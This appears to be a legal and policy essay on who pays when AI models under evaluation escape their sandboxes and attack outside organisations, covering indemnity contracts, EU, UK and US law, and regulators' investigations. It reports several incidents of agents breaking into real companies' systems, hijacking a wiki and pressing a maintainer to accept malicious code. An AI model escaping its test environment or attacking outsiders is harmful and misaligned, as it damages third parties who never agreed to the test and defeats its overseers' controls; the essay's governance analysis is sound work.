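Judge Barbier ruled that BP had to keep its promise to cover compensation claims against Transocean, even if Transocean had been grossly negligent. BP had argued that the law should not let a company pass on the cost of its own gross negligence. The judge reasoned that the two companies had roughly equal bargaining power and that the people harmed by the oil could still claim compensation. He also noted that Transocean could lose its crew and its rig through its own gross negligence, so BP's promise did not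 obviously encourage carelessness. He did not let Transocean pass on punitive damages or civil penalties, because they exist mainly to punish and deter, and they can't do that if somebody else pays them.

The judge did not decide whether Transocean had been grossly negligent. He also left open BP's argument that Transocean had broken the contract or increased BP's risk so much that the indemnity no longer applied. Five days later, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana applied the same reasoning to Halliburton, another of BP's contractors.

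Both companies presented the ruling as a victory. BP (2012) announced that contractors would be accountable for their actions, while Transocean said the ruling confirmed that BP was responsible for the economic damage. Investors seem to have agreed with Transocean. Claims Journal (2012) reported that Transocean's shares rose 8.9% in after-hours trading and BP's fell 0.6%. Transocean had $950 million of insurance for injuries and outsiders' claims, and BP was suing it for $40 billion, so the indemnity could be worth far more to Transocean than its insurance.

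The case also shows that indemnities do not always prevent disputes. A ruling on what the clauses meant came 21 months after the blowout and left several questions open. An indemnity probably prevents more disputes after an ordinary accident, when the sums are too small to justify a long fight over its wording.

### Outsiders have signed nothing

A pure knock-for-knock clause would allocate few losses in an AI evaluation, because a model that attacks a real company does hardly any direct damage to the developer or the evaluator. The judge's point about Transocean's rig doesn't apply either, because an evaluator that leaves its network open does not usually lose its own servers. Nearly all the harm falls on companies and people outside the test, so the contract has to specify who compensates them.

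Victims outside the contract never agreed to it, so it doesn't limit what they can claim. The Macondo ruling distinguishes an indemnity from a release, in which someone gives up the right to sue. An indemnity between a developer and an evaluator changes which of them ends up paying, but a victim can still sue either one.

The promise also depends on whether the company making it can pay. BP, the larger company, protected Transocean. If Irregular instead promised to cover a developer's liabilities, a large claim could use up its $80 million in funding and leave the developer to pay the rest. It therefore makes sense for the developer to carry most of the cost. But an evaluator that never pays anything has less reason to check its network, and concern for its reputation may not be enough to make it do so, since Irregular says it kept all its clients.

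### What the law covers, and whom it binds

The table summarises how the main laws apply to harm done during a test. Laws written specifically for AI put their main duties on developers. An evaluator is more likely to face general laws on hacking and negligence.

| Law | Does it cover harm during testing? | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Disputed for unreleased models | Companies that put models on the EU market, wherever they are based |
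| EU code of practice | Yes, including development before release | Developers that sign it |
| California's SB 53 | Only the most serious incidents | Developers of the largest models |
| New York's RAISE Act | Probably much the same as SB 53 | Large developers |
| British and American computer misuse laws | Yes, but mostly for deliberate acts | Anyone, including an evaluator |
| British and EU data protection law | Yes, if the breach affects personal data | Organisations that hold the data, including victims |

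The EU code helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act. It requires signatories to have qualified outside evaluators assess their models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). A developer is exempt if its model is already proven comparably safe or if reasonable efforts to find an evaluator fail. Evaluators must have technical expertise and follow strict security and confidentiality protocols, which appear to protect the developer's secrets rather than people outside the test.

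The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits signatories to managing risks throughout a model's life, including development before it goes on the market. A near miss can oblige a signatory to reassess its safety framework. The code also calls for developers to set up record-keeping before an incident, because the information is often scattered or overwritten by the time they learn of one.

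The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The code sets deadlines of two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The deadline for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment is 15 days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

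In the wiki case, OpenAI's agents stole nothing and did no measurable harm. The Next Web points out that no deadline clearly applies when a model misbehaves without concrete consequences. The same may be true of UK AISI's test, because the institute has found no resulting harm.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines more narrowly what developers must report. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, which includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophe (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage), and some cases where a model deceives its own developer. The break-ins of 2026 reportedly injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so they were probably not reportable. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing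 a new model for catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which its governor signed in December 2025, has been amended and now closely follows California's law, but it shortens the reporting time to 72 hours. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

### Hacking without a hacker

What Claude Opus 4.7 did to a real company's database would look like a straightforward crime if a person had done it, but when a model does it, prosecutors have to find a human with the necessary state of mind. Section 1 of Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires that a person intend to gain access and know that it is unauthorised. *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer, notes that section 3 also covers some reckless acts, and that "doing an act" includes causing one. But the firm doubts that recklessness applies when the person was unaware that the model would attack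 an outside system. Most offences under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also require intentional access.

Wrongly believing that a sandbox was offline would therefore help protect people from prosecution. This defence would be harder to use once they had been told that their models had reached the internet.

A civil claim is easier to make, because a victim can argue that the developer or the evaluator was careless without proving that anyone meant to attack. Showing that other evaluators were equally careless may not help the defence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) explains that American courts consider what was reasonable, not only what was common. In a 1932 case, a tugboat's owner breached its duty of care because the boat had no working radio receiver, although tugs commonly went without one. A receiver was cheap compared with the lost cargo. Testing a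 sandbox's connection also costs little compared with the damage a model can do.

Kierans and colleagues add that voluntary standards can gain legal force this way, because a court may use them to decide what was reasonable. The practices that the three US agencies published in October could be used as evidence against an evaluator that ignored them. It is less clear whether a company is automatically liable for an AI agent's misconduct, as an employer often is for an employee's, and HSF Kramer describes the question as untested.

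Data protection law has clearer rules, but they also burden the victim. Under British and EU law, an organisation that learns of a breach of personal data must normally notify its regulator within 72 hours, even if the attacker was a machine. The regulator may then examine the victim's own security. Most of the companies in the Irregular cases apparently had no idea that a model had broken in, so for any of them covered by these laws, the 72 hours would have begun when the developer called. The developer should therefore be ready to say which personal data the model saw.

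### The research exemption

Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and other EU laws still apply.

The EU AI Act uses the phrase "real world" for planned testing. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* describes this as temporary testing outside the laboratory, with human participants and prior approval from the authorities. A supposedly offline test that accidentally reaches the internet doesn't fit this description well, even if the model breaks into a real company. UK AISI's test comes a little closer because the institute deliberately put its agents online, but the people the agents approached had not agreed to take part.

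Lawyers also disagree about whether the reporting duty covers unreleased models. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the Hugging Face break-in probably fell outside the duty because the test was internal and the model was not on the market. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

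The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model, including this kind of testing, might count as putting it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, objected that this did not give companies legal certainty. The Commission has also said that developers' duties run from the start of a model's main training until its retirement (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

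One way to reconcile that statement with Article 2 is to read the Act as making a developer answerable for earlier tests once it releases the model. The Act would then cover the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that broke into outside systems in January, because Anthropic later released Opus 4.6. It would not cover Anthropic's research model unless the company released that too. This would be odd, since the danger to outsiders does not depend on whether the developer later releases the model.

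The exemption is much weaker for models already on the market. OpenAI had apparently released GPT-5.6 Sol before UK AISI tested it in July, since OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident earlier that month distinguished it from a "pre-release" model. If the model was available in the EU, Article 2's exclusion for testing before release would not apply.

### Investigations in Europe and the United States

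The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. It began by sending questions to more than 30 AI companies. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the questions covered security, external evaluation, monitoring and whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that hacked outside organisations.

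The Commission could open formal investigations in December or January, according to Bloomberg's sources cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The sources also suggested that the Commission could get around the research exemption by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the two companies' replies.

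Even a successful case might not fix the arrangement between a developer and its evaluator. Anthropic would have to answer for a test run on Irregular's network, while Irregular, which does not put the models on the market, would not face the same duties. The available remedies also fit poorly, because restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model would not close an open connection in a test. One lawyer told MLex that the EU's AI Office cannot restrict a model's sale, whereas Soares reports that it can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators could instead restrict models' internet access until developers solve the safety problems, which would address the cause more directly.

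The US Federal Trade Commission has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, as CBS News reported in October, and has reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Axios later reported that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The agency is using its general power over unfair and deceptive practices, which has no exemption for research. It could therefore examine a company's public statements about its safeguards even if the model was never on sale.

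### What a contract can do today

A developer and an evaluator can settle many of these matters without waiting for a regulator or a court, and they should start with insurance. A policy written for attacks on the insured company may not cover an attack by a model that the company was testing, so the evaluator should ask its insurer to confirm this coverage in writing. The insurer may also want to see the isolation log. Kierans and colleagues describe research on nuclear operators which found that well-documented safety management could reduce liability and make insurance easier to obtain.

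Each party also needs the right to audit the other's safety records. The developer could inspect the evaluator's firewall settings and connection tests, and the evaluator could inspect the record of which filters were off and who approved turning them off. HSF Kramer expects the outcome of any future dispute to depend on the record of which safeguards were in place and why. The contract should therefore require both parties to keep these records for as long as a victim could sue. If the evaluator needs to keep its tasks secret, a separate safety verifier could do the inspections.

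The contract has to include the duty to notify because most of the reporting laws don't cover the evaluator, and a developer can't report an incident it hasn't heard about. According to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*, UK AISI briefed authorities including the National Cyber Security Centre on the day it detected the problem. A contract with the notification chain proposed earlier would have required UK AISI to tell OpenAI first.

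Finally, the contract can promise victims prompt payment for listed costs, such as investigating the break-in, restoring data and notifying customers. American nuclear law, a partial model, caps the industry's liability at the available insurance in return for quick compensation. The cap can leave large losses unpaid. In an AI evaluation, the developer could pay victims first and cover whatever the evaluator's insurance does not.

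For example, if a break-in costs a company $600,000, the developer could pay the company that amount within 30 days. The evaluator would then repay the developer a quarter, or $150,000, if its sandbox was online when the agreement required it to be offline. The parties can check whether the sandbox was online without deciding who was careless, as with the surface of the water in BP's contract. The evaluator would still have a reason to check its network, but one mistake would be less likely to bankrupt it.

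The contract should allow victims to enforce this promise themselves, and victims who accept the money should keep the right to sue for more. A government institute may be unable to buy insurance or sign an open-ended indemnity, so it and the developer would need to agree beforehand on a budget for claims. The list of costs should also include people's time. The maintainer whom Claude Mythos 5 pressed to accept malicious code had no database to restore, but still had to spend time dealing with an attack that was part of someone else's test.
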